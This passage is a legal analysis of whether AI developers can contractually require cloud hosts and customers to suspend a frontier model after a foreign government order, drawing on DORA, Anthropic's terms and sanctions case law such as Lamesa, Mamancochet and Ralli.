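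Other American cloud companies rely more on engineering than on promises to sue. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of AWS. Authorised European staff also have access to a copy of the source code. Google sells a version of its cloud that needs no outside connection and can run its Gemini models. A model stored in either system would probably still run if the outside connection were cut. But these designs don't give the host a right to keep running another developer's model after that developer has withdrawn permission.

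Open weights come closest to filling the gap. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say that customers can choose from more than 11,000 open and commercial models in Foundry and run them in sovereign clouds. Microsoft can also set up models on a customer's own machines without any outside connection. Nobody can switch off such a copy remotely. A ministry worried about Washington wants that protection, but it would also prevent a regulator from remotely shutting down a dangerous model.

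### Customers who have to plan for a cut-off

Banks can't rely entirely on their suppliers to keep services running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. If a firm uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function, it must have an exit strategy. The firm must identify alternatives in advance, and write, test and review a plan for moving to them without disrupting its business. It must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier that would be hard to replace.

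Suppose a Dutch bank uses Claude through a cloud host to screen payments for fraud, and treats the screening as a critical function. DORA requires the bank to prepare for a foreign government ordering a stop, but doesn't entitle it to keep Claude when that happens. The bank might test the same screening on another developer's model and keep enough staff to check the riskiest payments by hand. Buying Claude through a second cloud would not help, as LLM Gateway's customers discovered in June. After the suspension, Gartner also advised companies to build systems that can switch between models.

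DORA could conflict with a strict suspension clause, though, because it requires contracts for critical functions to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. A host that has promised a developer it will stop within four hours can't also give the bank several months. The host could argue that the transition period is for ending a contract and that a suspension only interrupts it, but that argument gets weaker the longer the suspension lasts. Hosts would do better to tell banks about the four-hour duty when the banks sign, so that their exit plans can allow for losing the service that quickly.

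British regulators impose comparable duties, requiring banks to identify their important business services and set a limit on how much disruption each can tolerate. In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks what a firm would do if a frontier model disappeared at 48 hours' notice or less (in June the notice was a few hours at most), and expects regulators to ask the same.

These duties weaken the argument that hosts should refuse in order to protect their customers. A bank with a tested alternative would lose some money and accuracy in a suspension, but its depositors may not notice. The argument is much stronger for customers that no regulator has required to prepare, such as a small clinic that bought a note-taking tool without knowing which model was inside it.

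### The cost of waiting

Some harm can occur before a review is finished. Suppose that a model reliably helps people design a pathogen, and its developer asks hosts everywhere to suspend it. If most comply within four hours and one in Brazil starts a two-week review, anyone who wants that help can learn from the other hosts' compliance that the model is dangerous and where it is still available. A single user could get what they need in an afternoon, and suspending the model later would not take that information back.

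Leaving a dangerous model running could also do far more harm than suspending a safe one for three days. The first could contribute to deaths on a large scale, while the second would inconvenience many people and may harm a few whose systems had no fallback. So a fairly small chance that the warning is right can justify switching the model off first. But this argument depends on the warning being about a severe danger, which is hard for a host to judge from an unexplained order. Requiring hosts to obey whenever a government hinted at catastrophe would let any government get a model switched off that way.

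Switching a model off can also reduce safety. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their cybersecurity risks and weak safeguards. AI Frontiers replied that companies and governments need the same models to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. The reply is partly persuasive, since the June order took the models away from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as well as potential attackers. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because defenders can't release a repair overnight.

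### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

One compromise is for the host to stop the model immediately and for someone in the host's country to review the decision within days. American federal courts already do something similar when they order a person to stop doing something before hearing that person's side. Such an order normally lapses within 14 days unless the court extends it.

A contract might require the host to stop running a model within four hours and keep it offline for 72 hours. A local reviewer named in the contract would then decide whether the danger justifies a longer suspension in that country. This review goes further than the outside check in the earlier illustrative clause, where the evaluator could confirm a suspension simply because a foreign order existed. The local reviewer would also consider how losing the model would affect local users and whether a smaller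 step would be enough. If the danger was limited to hacking, the host might block hacking requests and leave the hospital's note-taking tool running.

The most important choice is what happens if the reviewer can't decide in time. If the model comes back by default, a government that won't share its evidence can keep it off for only 72 hours. If it stays off by default, that government can keep it off indefinitely. The default should probably depend on what the reviewer has received. If credible test results show that the model helps with a mass-casualty weapon, it should stay off while experts argue about the details, but it should come back if the reviewer has only a letter with no specifics.

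Under this design, AWS would have stopped Fable 5 in Stockholm on the evening of 12 June, as it did. By the evening of 15 June, a Swedish reviewer would have had Anthropic's statement that the flaw was minor, but nothing from the American government. Under the default for unexplained orders, the model would have come back more than two weeks before 1 July. But AWS is an American company and could have faced American penalties for restarting it. Anthropic could hardly have agreed to the restart either, because the American government had just forbidden it to serve foreigners. The design would work better when the developer suspends a model on its own initiative, or when the order comes from a government with less power over the host.

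Finding a reviewer would be difficult too. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models, but many countries have nobody who could assess a claim about pathogen design in three days. They could rely on another country's institute, or on an independent evaluator whom the host and developer choose together. A local government agency may also have its own political reasons for wanting the model to stay on, so an independent evaluator seems the better choice if governments will show it secret evidence.

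Developers might accept a review if it came only after the shutdown. They would still get the four hours that matter most in an emergency. A host would also have less reason to refuse the first request if it could restart the model after an unjustified order. The host would need that right in writing, because restarting the model could otherwise breach the contract.

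## Does a suspension clause cover an order made in another country?

Anthropic's standard terms do not mention foreign orders. To suspend a customer because of one, Anthropic has to rely on a clause that seems intended for more ordinary problems, such as hacking and customers who break the rules. The closest ground is that supplying the customer is "prohibited by applicable law". Those words probably cover an American order that forbids an American developer to serve foreigners. They are a poor fit for an order from a country with little power over the developer, and a worse fit for a developer that voluntarily withdraws a model for safety reasons.

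Anthropic has a strong reason to stay within the listed grounds. Its terms exclude all liability for a "Service Suspension", which they define as a suspension on those grounds only. For any other suspension, Anthropic would have to rely on its general cap on damages.

### The grounds in Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's current commercial terms allow it to cut off all or part of a customer's access on the grounds below. The first four require only that Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that the ground exists, while the last two require the event to have happened.

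| Ground | When a foreign order might satisfy it |
|---|---|
| A risk to, or attack on, any of the services | The problem behind the order also threatens the service itself |
| The customer or its users break the law, Anthropic's policies or the limits on use | The customer keeps giving access to people the order excludes |
| Applicable law prohibits supplying the customer | The order reaches Anthropic's supply to that customer |
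| Supplying the customer would materially raise the cost of the service | Anthropic could go on serving the customer lawfully only with expensive checks |
| A vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide access | A cloud or data-centre company obeys the order first |
| The customer fails to pay | Never |

The ground about prohibited supply applies only if the law prohibits Anthropic from supplying the particular customer. For European customers, "Anthropic" means the Irish company rather than the American parent, so the law must prohibit the Irish company from supplying them.

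The terms don't define "applicable law". Elsewhere, each side promises to obey all laws applicable to providing or using the services, which suggests that a law is applicable if it applies to the activity, whichever law governs the contract. A customer might argue that "applicable law" means the law governing the contract, which is Irish or Californian, but this is hard to reconcile with the document's separate defined term for that law, "Governing Laws".

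The export clause also treats American law as applicable, even for a French customer whose contract is under Irish law. It bars customers from giving access to people or countries where "U.S. or other applicable international law" prohibits it, and the word "other" implies that U.S. law is one of the applicable laws. However, the clause restricts what the customer does, and breaking it is not a listed ground for suspension. Anthropic would have to argue that a customer who breaks it also breaks the general promise to obey the law, which is a listed ground.

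"Reasonably believes" gives Anthropic some room for error. If a government orders it to stop and a court later finds the order unlawful, the suspension would probably still have been justified while the order stood. "Reasonably" may not also qualify "determines", in which case Anthropic could just decide that a ground exists. An arbitrator would probably apply the word to both verbs, because otherwise it would give customers no protection. A customer could not rely on the usual rule that ambiguous wording counts against the side that wrote it, because under these terms neither side counts as the drafter.

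Anthropic does not lose a right by delaying, so it could study an order for a week while still serving the customer, and then suspend. It must try to restore access once the cause of the suspension is gone, but the clause does not require it to remove the cause, for instance by challenging the order in court.

### The older cloud terms

Anthropic (2024) wrote in its September 2024 terms for Bedrock that it "may require that AWS suspend" a customer's access. Its March 2024 terms for Google's Vertex AI used the same wording about Google (Anthropic, 2024). By August 2025, the clause in the copy of the Bedrock terms that AWS publishes no longer mentioned AWS and stated that Anthropic "may suspend" the customer.

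Under the older wording, Anthropic could *require* AWS to suspend access but promised only to *request* that AWS resume it. If Anthropic chose those verbs carefully, its supply agreement let it force AWS to suspend access but not to restore it. This is a guess about a confidential agreement, based on a document to which AWS was not a party. The 2025 change in wording doesn't show that AWS's duties changed, because the new Bedrock text matches Anthropic's standard terms almost word for word, and Anthropic may just have wanted the same terms everywhere.

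The change narrowed one ground for suspension. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could suspend a customer if a vendor of either company had cut off something needed for access. The later version applies only if the vendor cuts off Anthropic. If a data-centre company in Stockholm obeyed an order and stopped serving AWS, the newer wording might not cover the resulting suspension, although the older wording would have.

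Cohere's right to require a suspension depends on the customer's conduct, so a foreign order would matter mainly if a customer defied it. But Cohere's customers on Bedrock accept that the marketplace operator may make changes that affect their access, and that Cohere is not liable for the marketplace's availability. If AWS took down a Cohere model because of a foreign order, the customer would have little ground for complaint under its contract with Cohere.

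### How courts read similar words

No court is known to have decided whether a foreign order justifies suspending an AI model. The closest decisions are about economic sanctions. Banks and insurers often include contract clauses that let them withhold payment when sanctions restrict it, and the people expecting payment sometimes sue.

The English High Court's *Mamancochet Mining Limited v Aegis Managing Agency Limited and Others* (2018) concerned two cargoes of steel, worth about $3.8 million, stolen from storage in Iran in 2012. The insurers accepted that the claim was otherwise valid but refused to pay, citing a clause that excused them "to the extent that" payment "would expose" them to sanctions under the laws of the United States, among others. President Trump had announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal with Iran, but a winding-down period allowed such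 payments until 4 November.

The judge ruled on 12 October that the insurers had to pay. The clause protected them only if American law actually prohibited the payment. The risk that officials might wrongly think it did was not enough, and insurers who wanted protection against that risk needed clear wording in the contract. Even a real prohibition would have suspended the debt only while the prohibition lasted.

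Anthropic's phrase "reasonably believes" looks like the kind of clear wording the insurers lacked. It moves some of the risk of a mistake onto the customer. Like the insurers, a host whose contract excused it only when supply "is prohibited" would have to be right about the foreign law.

Two years later, in *Lamesa v Cynergy* (2020), the English Court of Appeal ruled for a bank that relied on a weaker prohibition. Cynergy, an English bank, had borrowed £30 million from Lamesa, a Cypriot company. About three and a half months after the loan, the United States put Lamesa's ultimate owner, Viktor Vekselberg, on a sanctions list. Under American law, foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions for people on the list risked restrictions on their accounts at American banks, but the law did not forbid an English bank to pay Lamesa. Cynergy stopped paying interest, relying on a clause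 that excused non-payment "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law".

The court held that the threat counted as a prohibition in practice. It accepted that the clause, read alone, seemed to cover only laws that directly bound the borrower, but this was a standard clause for international banks, and on that reading it would almost never have applied. The EU's Blocking Regulation, which forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, also treats threats of this kind as a "requirement or prohibition". Lord Justice Arnold did not dissent, but the result troubled him because a bank that withholds money to avoid a risk of punishment may not be complying with anything.

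The risk of American punishment helped the bank but not the insurers. The reason seems to be that the American statute targeted the bank's payment, and the only uncertainty was whether the government would act. American rules allowed the insurers to pay, so there was nothing to punish. A developer can probably rely on a foreign law that plainly targets the supply in question, even if punishment is uncertain. If the law permits the supply, a fear that officials will misread it probably isn't enough, unless the developer's contract protects a reasonable mistake.

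In *Kuvera Resources Pte Ltd v JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2023), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide who judges whether a restriction applies. JPMorgan had promised to pay Kuvera, a coal trader, when Kuvera presented the right shipping documents. Under the bank's terms, it did not have to pay if the documents involved a ship "listed in or otherwise subject to any applicable restriction", and those restrictions included American sanctions. The Omnia, which carried the coal, was not on the American government's published list, but JPMorgan had put the ship on its own list because it suspected that the owners were Syrian. The bank refused to pay about $2.4 million.

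The trial judge ruled for the bank. Clyde & Co's *Singapore Court of Appeal hands down decision on sanctions clause* (2023) explains that he considered the clause valid and narrow, and thought that paying would have exposed JPMorgan to an American penalty. The Court of Appeal disagreed because JPMorgan had to prove that the ship really was subject to a restriction, and its evidence about who owned the ship in 2019 was inconclusive. About six months after refusing to pay, the bank obtained a letter in which the American sanctions office said that payment would have been an "apparent violation". The letter was not enough, partly because the office was relying on the bank's own research. JPMorgan's caution may have been sensible risk management, but the contract did not allow it to refuse payment on that basis. Watson Farley & Williams' *Payment permitted?* (2023) adds that the court did not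 decide whether such clauses are compatible with this kind of payment promise.

Anthropic was in a better position in June than JPMorgan because it had to show only a reasonable belief and had received a formal directive before it acted. But it would still have needed evidence for its belief. If the government had refused to let Anthropic show the letter to an arbitrator, Anthropic would have had to rely on its own description, perhaps supported by the official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A reseller that suspended customers because of a news report would have found it harder to justify doing so.

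Some customers will try to remove the obstacle themselves. In the UK Supreme Court's *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), MUR had agreed to make monthly shipments of bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine, and RTI had agreed to pay in dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company, which was likely to delay the dollar payments. MUR stopped the shipments under a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when certain events outside its control prevent it from performing. The event had to be outside "immediate" control, according to the extract in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *RTI v MUR Shipping*. The clause also did not apply if MUR could overcome the problem by "reasonable endeavors". RTI offered to pay in euros and cover MUR's resulting losses.

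The arbitrators thought MUR should have accepted euros, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that reasonable endeavours means trying to perform the contract as the parties wrote it, so MUR did not have to accept euros under a contract for dollars unless the contract clearly required it to.

A customer might have made Anthropic a similar offer in June, promising to check its employees' passports and pay any fine. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, Anthropic could have refused, because its terms contain no such arrangement. A customer whose contract promised Fable 5 by name could likewise have refused Claude Opus 4.8 as a substitute, even if the older model would have met its needs.

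All four cases come from England and Singapore, but Anthropic's terms choose Irish or Californian law. An arbitrator in Dublin would probably find the English cases persuasive. An arbitrator in San Francisco would start from California's rules for interpreting contracts and might give the English cases little weight.

### An order from Tokyo and a customer in Munich

Suppose a Japanese regulator orders Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which an insurer in Munich uses under Anthropic's standard terms. The insurer's contract is with Anthropic's Irish company, and Irish law governs it.

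If the order covers only supply within Japan, Anthropic can't suspend the insurer on the ground that supply is prohibited, because no law stops the Irish company from serving Munich. Anthropic could remove Japan from the list of supported countries incorporated in its terms and then suspend anyone who kept using Claude there, but that wouldn't help it suspend the insurer either.

The harder case is a Japanese order to withdraw the model worldwide, backed by a threat to fine Anthropic's business in Japan. The insurer would say that Japanese law does not normally decide what an Irish company may sell in Germany, so the law does not prohibit those sales. Anthropic would rely on *Lamesa*, where a threat from abroad counted as a prohibition because the bank could not ignore it and carry on its ordinary business. The more business Anthropic had in Japan, the stronger this argument would be.

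The argument has two weak points. In *Lamesa*, the bank that faced the threat also owed the money. Here the threat is to a Japanese business, but the Irish company owes the service, and an arbitrator might not treat the group as one company. The wording is also less favourable, because Cynergy had to show why it withheld the money, whereas Anthropic has to show a reasonable belief that the law prohibits the supply. The insurer probably has the better case, though Anthropic's good faith might help if its lawyers had advised that the order was binding.

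If the order came from the US government, as it did in June, and covered all foreign nationals, the Irish company would have good grounds for believing that the law prohibits supplying the insurer. Its American parent makes the model, and the Irish company presumably can't supply it without the parent. American export rules can also apply to American software abroad. The Irish company might also invoke the ground about vendors by arguing that its parent had cut it off, but calling a parent company's model a "third-party" product is a stretch.

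The answer can also depend on how the customer gets the model. Under the March 2024 terms for Vertex AI, a German customer contracted with the American parent under Californian law, so the argument about the Irish company would not have arisen, and an American order would have bound the company that owed the service. This would have made little difference for the Japanese order.

If a contract says which foreign laws count, an arbitrator might not need to ask where a law comes from. The insurance policy in *Mamancochet* named the laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and JPMorgan's terms gave priority to American law. The loan agreement in *Lamesa* named no country, and the parties had to go to the Court of Appeal to find out whether American sanctions counted. However, if it was doubtful whether a law applied, that agreement allowed the bank to avoid default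 by following the advice of independent lawyers within 14 days. An AI supplier that is unsure about a Japanese order would benefit from a similar provision.

### American customers in June 2026

The June directive forbade Anthropic to serve foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off Americans. A hypothetical design studio in Ohio, whose three employees are all American citizens, bought Fable 5 under the standard terms, which are governed by Californian law. It lost access on 12 June even though no order prohibited Anthropic from serving it.

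Anthropic would answer that it needed only a reasonable belief, and that on a Friday evening it couldn't tell which customers had foreign users. This is a good argument for a large company, because the customer is the whole organisation, its employees use the model through its account, and a business with thousands of staff almost certainly employs some foreign nationals. The argument is weaker for the studio, because the clause concerns supply to the studio itself. Anthropic knew that some of its customers employed foreign nationals, but had no particular reason to think the studio did.

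*Mamancochet* helps the studio, because the insurers could not refuse a payment that American law allowed. But the insurers had time to take advice on what the rules permitted, while Anthropic had to decide within hours, under an order that took effect immediately. A court applying the word "reasonably" would presumably take that into account.

The studio's case would have improved as the days passed, because Anthropic could have asked business customers to confirm in writing that only Americans would use the model. Its terms already require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about their identity, but only if the requests support compliance with its usage policy. The partial return of Mythos 5 to American organisations on 26 June suggests that sorting customers this way was possible by then. Anthropic could reply that it had waited for the government's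 approval even for those customers, and that a written promise might not have satisfied the Commerce Department.

Anthropic might have a stronger argument under the cost ground, which applies if serving a customer "would result in a material increase in the cost" of the service. Serving only Americans would have required expensive nationality checks on every user. The studio could object that Anthropic had publicly said it couldn't check nationality reliably, not that checking was too expensive. The terms also don't specify how large a material increase must be, or whether to compare it with one customer's fees or the cost of the whole service.

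Anthropic would struggle to argue that the bypass that led to the order was a risk to its services, because it publicly played down the bypass on the day of the suspension. Bypassing a model's safeguards could fairly count as an attack on the service, since the safeguards are part of it. But an arbitrator would want Anthropic to explain how it could also have believed that this bypass was dangerous enough to justify a worldwide suspension.

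The force majeure clause raises a similar problem about causes. It excuses a failure "to the extent caused by" circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control. The order was beyond Anthropic's control, and it directly caused foreign customers to lose access. The studio lost access only because Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from the rest. If separating them was impossible on 12 June, the clause probably covers the studio's loss of access that evening, and perhaps for the following days.

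A more basic problem for the studio is that Anthropic's standard terms do not promise that any particular model will stay available. They let customers use "the Services", which Anthropic provides "as available" and without any warranty of uninterrupted use, and the studio still had Claude Opus 4.8. The studio could argue that if Anthropic were free to remove any part of the services at any time, it would not have needed to list grounds for suspending part of them. That is a fair point, but it may not be enough to turn general permission into a right to Fable 5. A business that had negotiated guaranteed access to the model would not have this problem.

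### Thirty days' notice

Anthropic can end a customer's contract without giving a reason if it gives 30 days' notice. If it had given notice on 12 June, the contracts would have ended on 12 July, eleven days after Fable 5 came back. Throughout the suspension, Anthropic would have had to either violate the order by serving foreign nationals or withhold a service it still owed.

Ending the contract also goes too far, because the customer loses every model, not just the suspended one. Anthropic's right to end a contract immediately when the law prohibits supply has the same problem. That right is fast enough, but it depends on the same applicable-law wording as the suspension clause, so it adds no cover for an American studio or for an insurer in Munich facing a Japanese order.

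Anthropic could also have rewritten its terms, because a change made "in response to changes to law or regulation" takes effect without the usual 30-day wait. On the evening of 12 June, it might have posted a new clause allowing it to suspend anybody affected by a government order, no matter whom the order named. Customers would have replied that no law had changed, because the Commerce Department had only applied existing export law to one company. Anthropic could have answered that the directive created a legal restriction that had not existed that morning. Neither argument is obviously wrong, but Anthropic would be rash to depend on a clause written after the order arrived.

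Thirty days is more useful for preparing for a foreign order than for responding to one. If Anthropic added foreign orders to its standard terms now as a ground for suspension, it would not have to argue about the meaning of "applicable law" when the next order arrives.

### Differences between a payment and a service

Sanctions cases are only partly comparable. English judges read sanctions clauses strictly because they excuse someone from paying a debt, and courts require clear words to do that. A promise of access to an online service "as available" is much weaker than the promise in a loan or an insurance policy, so a court might be more generous to Anthropic than the High Court was to the insurers.

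The clause in *Lamesa* only postponed the debt, which influenced the Court of Appeal. Lamesa would still be entitled to its interest after the sanctions ended. A suspension is harsher in this respect, because a customer who lost Fable 5 for most of June could not use those weeks in July. An arbitrator might therefore hesitate to read the clause broadly.

The sanctions cases also don't settle the question that matters most for a cloud host, which is whether one party can make another stop. The bank in *Lamesa*, the insurers, JPMorgan and MUR all wanted permission to withhold their own performance. Anthropic is in the same position when it suspends a customer, because it withholds its own service. But when it asks AWS or an operator in Brazil to switch off a running copy, it needs them to have a duty to stop. A clause under which Anthropic "may suspend" a customer doesn't create that duty,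 however broadly a court reads "applicable law".

A host that obeyed a foreign order could use the cases to defend itself. If its contracts let it suspend customers when the law prohibits supply, *Lamesa* would help it explain why an American legal threat counted as a prohibition. The cases would help far less if the host had suspended a customer as a favour to a developer. With no law threatening the host, the customer could say that the host had chosen to stop.

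### A safety withdrawal without an order

Suppose Anthropic's own tests show that a new model gives real help to people designing a pathogen, and Anthropic wants to switch it off for every customer tonight, although nobody has ordered it to. A fast suspension could matter most in this case, but the listed grounds for suspension cover it poorly.

The ground about risks to the services most naturally covers threats to their security or operation, such as stolen weights or a flood of malicious traffic, and not dangers to other people. Anthropic could argue that a service that helps make weapons is at risk of lawsuits, seizure or ruin, but that reading would make almost any bad news a ground for suspension. The ground about customers who break the rules would let Anthropic suspend the person designing the pathogen, but not the thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. Force majeure doesn't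 help either, because a decision by Anthropic itself is hardly a circumstance beyond its control.

JPMorgan's internal list in *Kuvera* resembles a developer's internal safety findings. The bank had investigated carefully, found worrying signs and decided not to take the risk. It still lost, because the contract required a restriction to apply, and the bank's concern was not enough. Anthropic's "reasonably believes" wording would not solve this problem, because the belief must be about one of the clause's listed grounds, and a model's danger to the public is not one of them.

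Anthropic may be able to bring a safety decision under the legal ground. If the safety framework that it has to follow under California's SB 53 said it would stop supplying a model after a certain test result, continuing to supply the model could break Californian law. Anthropic would then have reason to believe that applicable law prohibits supply, even though it chose the policy itself. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. It would work only if the framework contained a firm commitment, and a customer in Munich could object that the commitment did not clearly extend to supply by the Irish company.

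Anthropic's best answer to ordinary customers is probably that it never promised them the model. It could stop offering the model, leave the rest of the service running and rely on the words "as available". Customers with negotiated guarantees would be in a stronger position. To suspend the model for them, or for any host that runs its own copy, Anthropic would need a contractual ground that mentions safety evidence, as a purpose-built clause would. An operator in Brazil that had promised only to obey applicable law could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still be entitled to keep the model running.

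## Would a court or arbitrator in another country enforce the clause?

Suppose a hosting company in Brazil has promised to stop running its copy of an American model within four hours whenever a government orders the developer to stop supplying the model, even if the order does not bind the host. The American government issues such an order, the developer notifies the host, and the host refuses to stop. Their contract is governed by English law and provides for arbitration in London.

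The developer would probably win in London. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's public orders, but here the tribunal would only be enforcing the host's promise. The developer would have more trouble if a local law forbade the host to stop, or if a Brazilian court took months to act on the award.

### Who hears the dispute

An ordinary forum clause can hinder a quick shutdown. Under Anthropic's standard terms, for example, neither side can start an arbitration until 45 days after a formal notice of the dispute. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, so it would have ended before an arbitration about it could begin.

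Anthropic keeps the right to seek an injunction without waiting for the arbitrator. But another clause requires any lawsuit that doesn't have to go to arbitration to be brought "exclusively" in the courts of Ireland or California. A customer in São Paulo could argue that Anthropic had promised not to seek an injunction in Brazil, where a judge could enforce it most directly. An agreement with a host should let the developer seek urgent orders wherever the host runs the model.

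If the contract had no forum clause, the developer would probably have to sue in Brazil. Brazilian judges have traditionally applied the law of the country where the parties made the contract, and have been wary of letting them choose a different law. But Brazil's Arbitration Act of 1996 lets parties choose the law that applies in an arbitration. Arbitration is therefore the safer way to make sure the agreed law applies if the host is Brazilian.

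European courts give businesses more freedom to choose which country's law governs a contract. The EU's Rome I Regulation lets them choose almost any law, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The chosen law also determines whether the clause is valid.

### A foreign order and a private promise

If the US Commerce Department itself sued the Brazilian host in London, it would almost certainly lose. English courts don't enforce foreign tax or criminal laws, and they have extended this refusal to other laws through which a foreign state exercises its sovereign powers. In *Attorney-General of New Zealand v Ortiz*, New Zealand tried to recover a Maori carving exported without permission. In 1982, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce New Zealand's export law, and the House of Lords later dismissed the case on a narrower ground.

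The developer's claim is different because the host agreed to the duty, and the order only triggers it. Similarly, a loan agreement can let a bank charge a borrower more when the central bank raises interest rates. A bank that does so is enforcing the loan agreement, not the central bank's decision.

The host's best reply is that the developer is acting as an agent of the US government, because courts also refuse to enforce foreign public law indirectly, through a private claimant. In the Irish case *Peter Buchanan Ltd v McVey*, the liquidator of a Scottish company sued its former owner for money he had taken out of it. This looked like an ordinary company-law claim, but the Irish courts dismissed it because the money would have gone to the British tax authority.

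A developer usually has more at stake than that liquidator did. It may face penalties if the model keeps running, and it may agree that the model is dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic could not easily have argued that the model was dangerous, because it had publicly disagreed with the order. But it would still have been protecting itself from American penalties, which should have been enough for the claim to count as its own. Letting safety evidence trigger the suspension separately would avoid much of this argument, because the tribunal could then rule for the developer without relying on any government's order.

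### Three cases about foreign orders

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Ralli Brothers v. Compania Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920). Ralli, an English firm, hired a Spanish ship in July 1918 to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona for £50 a ton. It paid half the freight in London. The other half was due in Barcelona, but when the ship arrived in December a Spanish decree capped freight on jute at 875 pesetas a ton, well below the agreed price. The shipowners claimed the difference from Ralli.

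English law governed the contract and did not forbid the payment. Ralli still won because the payment had to be made in Spain, where it was illegal. Lord Justice Scrutton reasoned that when a contract requires an act abroad, the parties normally intend an implied term that the duty lasts only while the act is legal there.

The contract contained an exception for "restraint of princes", an old shipping term for government interference. The trial judge thought it protected Ralli, but the appeal judges left the point open because it might have protected only the shipowners. Scrutton advised future parties to write "mutually excepted" if they wanted the exception to cover both sides. A clearer clause would have given Ralli the same result with less argument. A clause requiring the full £50 regardless of Spanish law would probably have failed, because Scrutton also thought English courts should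 not help anyone break the laws of other independent states.

In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust* (1989), the prohibition came from a country where the defendant did not have to perform. The United States froze Libyan government property on 8 January 1986. Bankers Trust, a New York bank, then refused to hand over money in the Libyan bank's London account, which *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts* puts at almost $300 million. According to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*, the US Treasury secretary told Bankers Trust's chairman by phone that the bank could not make the transfers.

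The Libyan bank won. The High Court later explained in *Litasco v Banque El Amana* (2025) that the Libyan bank had asked for cash in London, and nobody had argued that handing it over there would involve an illegal act in New York. Bankers Trust would probably have won if the account terms had expressly let it withhold money while American law forbade its head office to pay. It could then have relied on the contract, regardless of where the cash was handed over.

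The Dutch Sensor case concerned American export controls. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, agreed in 1982 to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*, Sensor refused to deliver because of the American embargo against a Soviet pipeline. In June the United States had extended its export rules to companies that Americans owned or controlled, wherever those companies did business. The European Community objected in *EC Comments* (1982) that the extension seemed to conflict with international law and principles of American law.

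In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company, to deliver to its French buyer. The headnote lists possible justifications for the American rule, including the company's nationality, the protection of national interests and the sale's effects on the United States. The court did not think any of them allowed the United States to control this sale.

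If the sales contract had excused Sensor whenever American law forbade its parent's subsidiaries to deliver, the court could have treated the embargo as a fact that ended Sensor's duty, without accepting that the embargo bound a Dutch company. The same reasoning helps a developer that wants a host to stop running a model, provided the host has promised to stop in response to an order even if the order doesn't bind it.

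### Two later Dutch cases

A contract can mention foreign government action and still give little protection. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) describes a dispute between an Iranian company and Pipe Survey, a Dutch firm that had agreed to inspect six pipelines in Iran. On 5 May 2018 they agreed to start in August. Three days later the United States announced it would reimpose its sanctions, and Pipe Survey suspended the work.

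The contract excused delays due to causes outside Pipe Survey's reasonable control, including "governmental infringement". The Rotterdam court accepted that these words could cover American sanctions, but ruled against Pipe Survey because the inspections were legal in the EU and possible in practice. The United States accounted for only 14% of the company's business, and losing that would not have endangered its survival.

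A model host with only this kind of clause might have to show that obeying the customer would ruin it, which a large host with customers around the world would struggle to do. The contract should let the host suspend the model because the order exists, without having to prove how badly it would suffer.

The other Dutch case is closer to AI because it concerned software. Exact, a Dutch company, supplied software to a distributor in Curaçao that sold it to companies in Cuba. Exact stopped after the American investment firm KKR bought it. In 2019 a court in The Hague ordered Exact to keep supplying the distributor, holding that Exact and its shareholders had to bear the risk of liability in the United States. A court might likewise order a host to keep serving customers if it stopped only because an American company had bought it.

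Dutch courts take a different approach to sanctions that bind the parties. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court backs contract termination over Russian sanctions* reports that a court allowed a Dutch-owned company to end a dredging contract in Russia because carrying it out would have breached EU sanctions. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* adds that some EU sanctions laws bar certain parties from bringing claims over affected contracts. An EU order that bound a host in Amsterdam could therefore excuse the host from serving customers even if its contracts had no suspension clause.

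### When local law forbids the host to stop

The *Ralli* rule could help the Brazilian host refuse to stop, because the host promised to switch off machines in Brazil, which makes Brazilian law relevant. If a Brazilian statute required the host to keep serving hospitals, an arbitrator applying English law would probably excuse it from switching off service to them.

*Litasco* limits this defence. A Mauritanian bank had guaranteed a loan by Litasco, an oil trader based in Switzerland, and had owed Litasco $1.8 million since January 2022. In April and May 2024, Mauritanian courts made orders that, according to the bank's expert, prohibited payment. The High Court ruled for Litasco without a full trial. It held that *Ralli* covers foreign legislation and regulations but not foreign court orders, which must satisfy separate rules on recognition.

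Suppose a hospital in São Paulo persuades a Brazilian judge to order the host to keep the model running. Under *Ralli*, the order would probably not excuse the breach in London, so the host could face penalties in Brazil for suspending the model or damages in London for keeping it running. The clause should therefore make an explicit exception for local court orders as well as local laws, because an exception for "the law" of Brazil might not cover an order against one company.

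The Mauritanian bank was also late. It could have paid lawfully for more than two years before the first order, so it could not use the order as an excuse. A host that ignored a four-hour deadline would have the same problem if Brazil prohibited the shutdown three days later.

A party also has to try to avoid the illegality. The High Court cited two cases in which companies said American sanctions prevented them from paying but had not done enough to obtain an American licence. If Brazilian law let a regulator approve the shutdown, the host would have to apply for that approval before claiming that it couldn't shut the model down.

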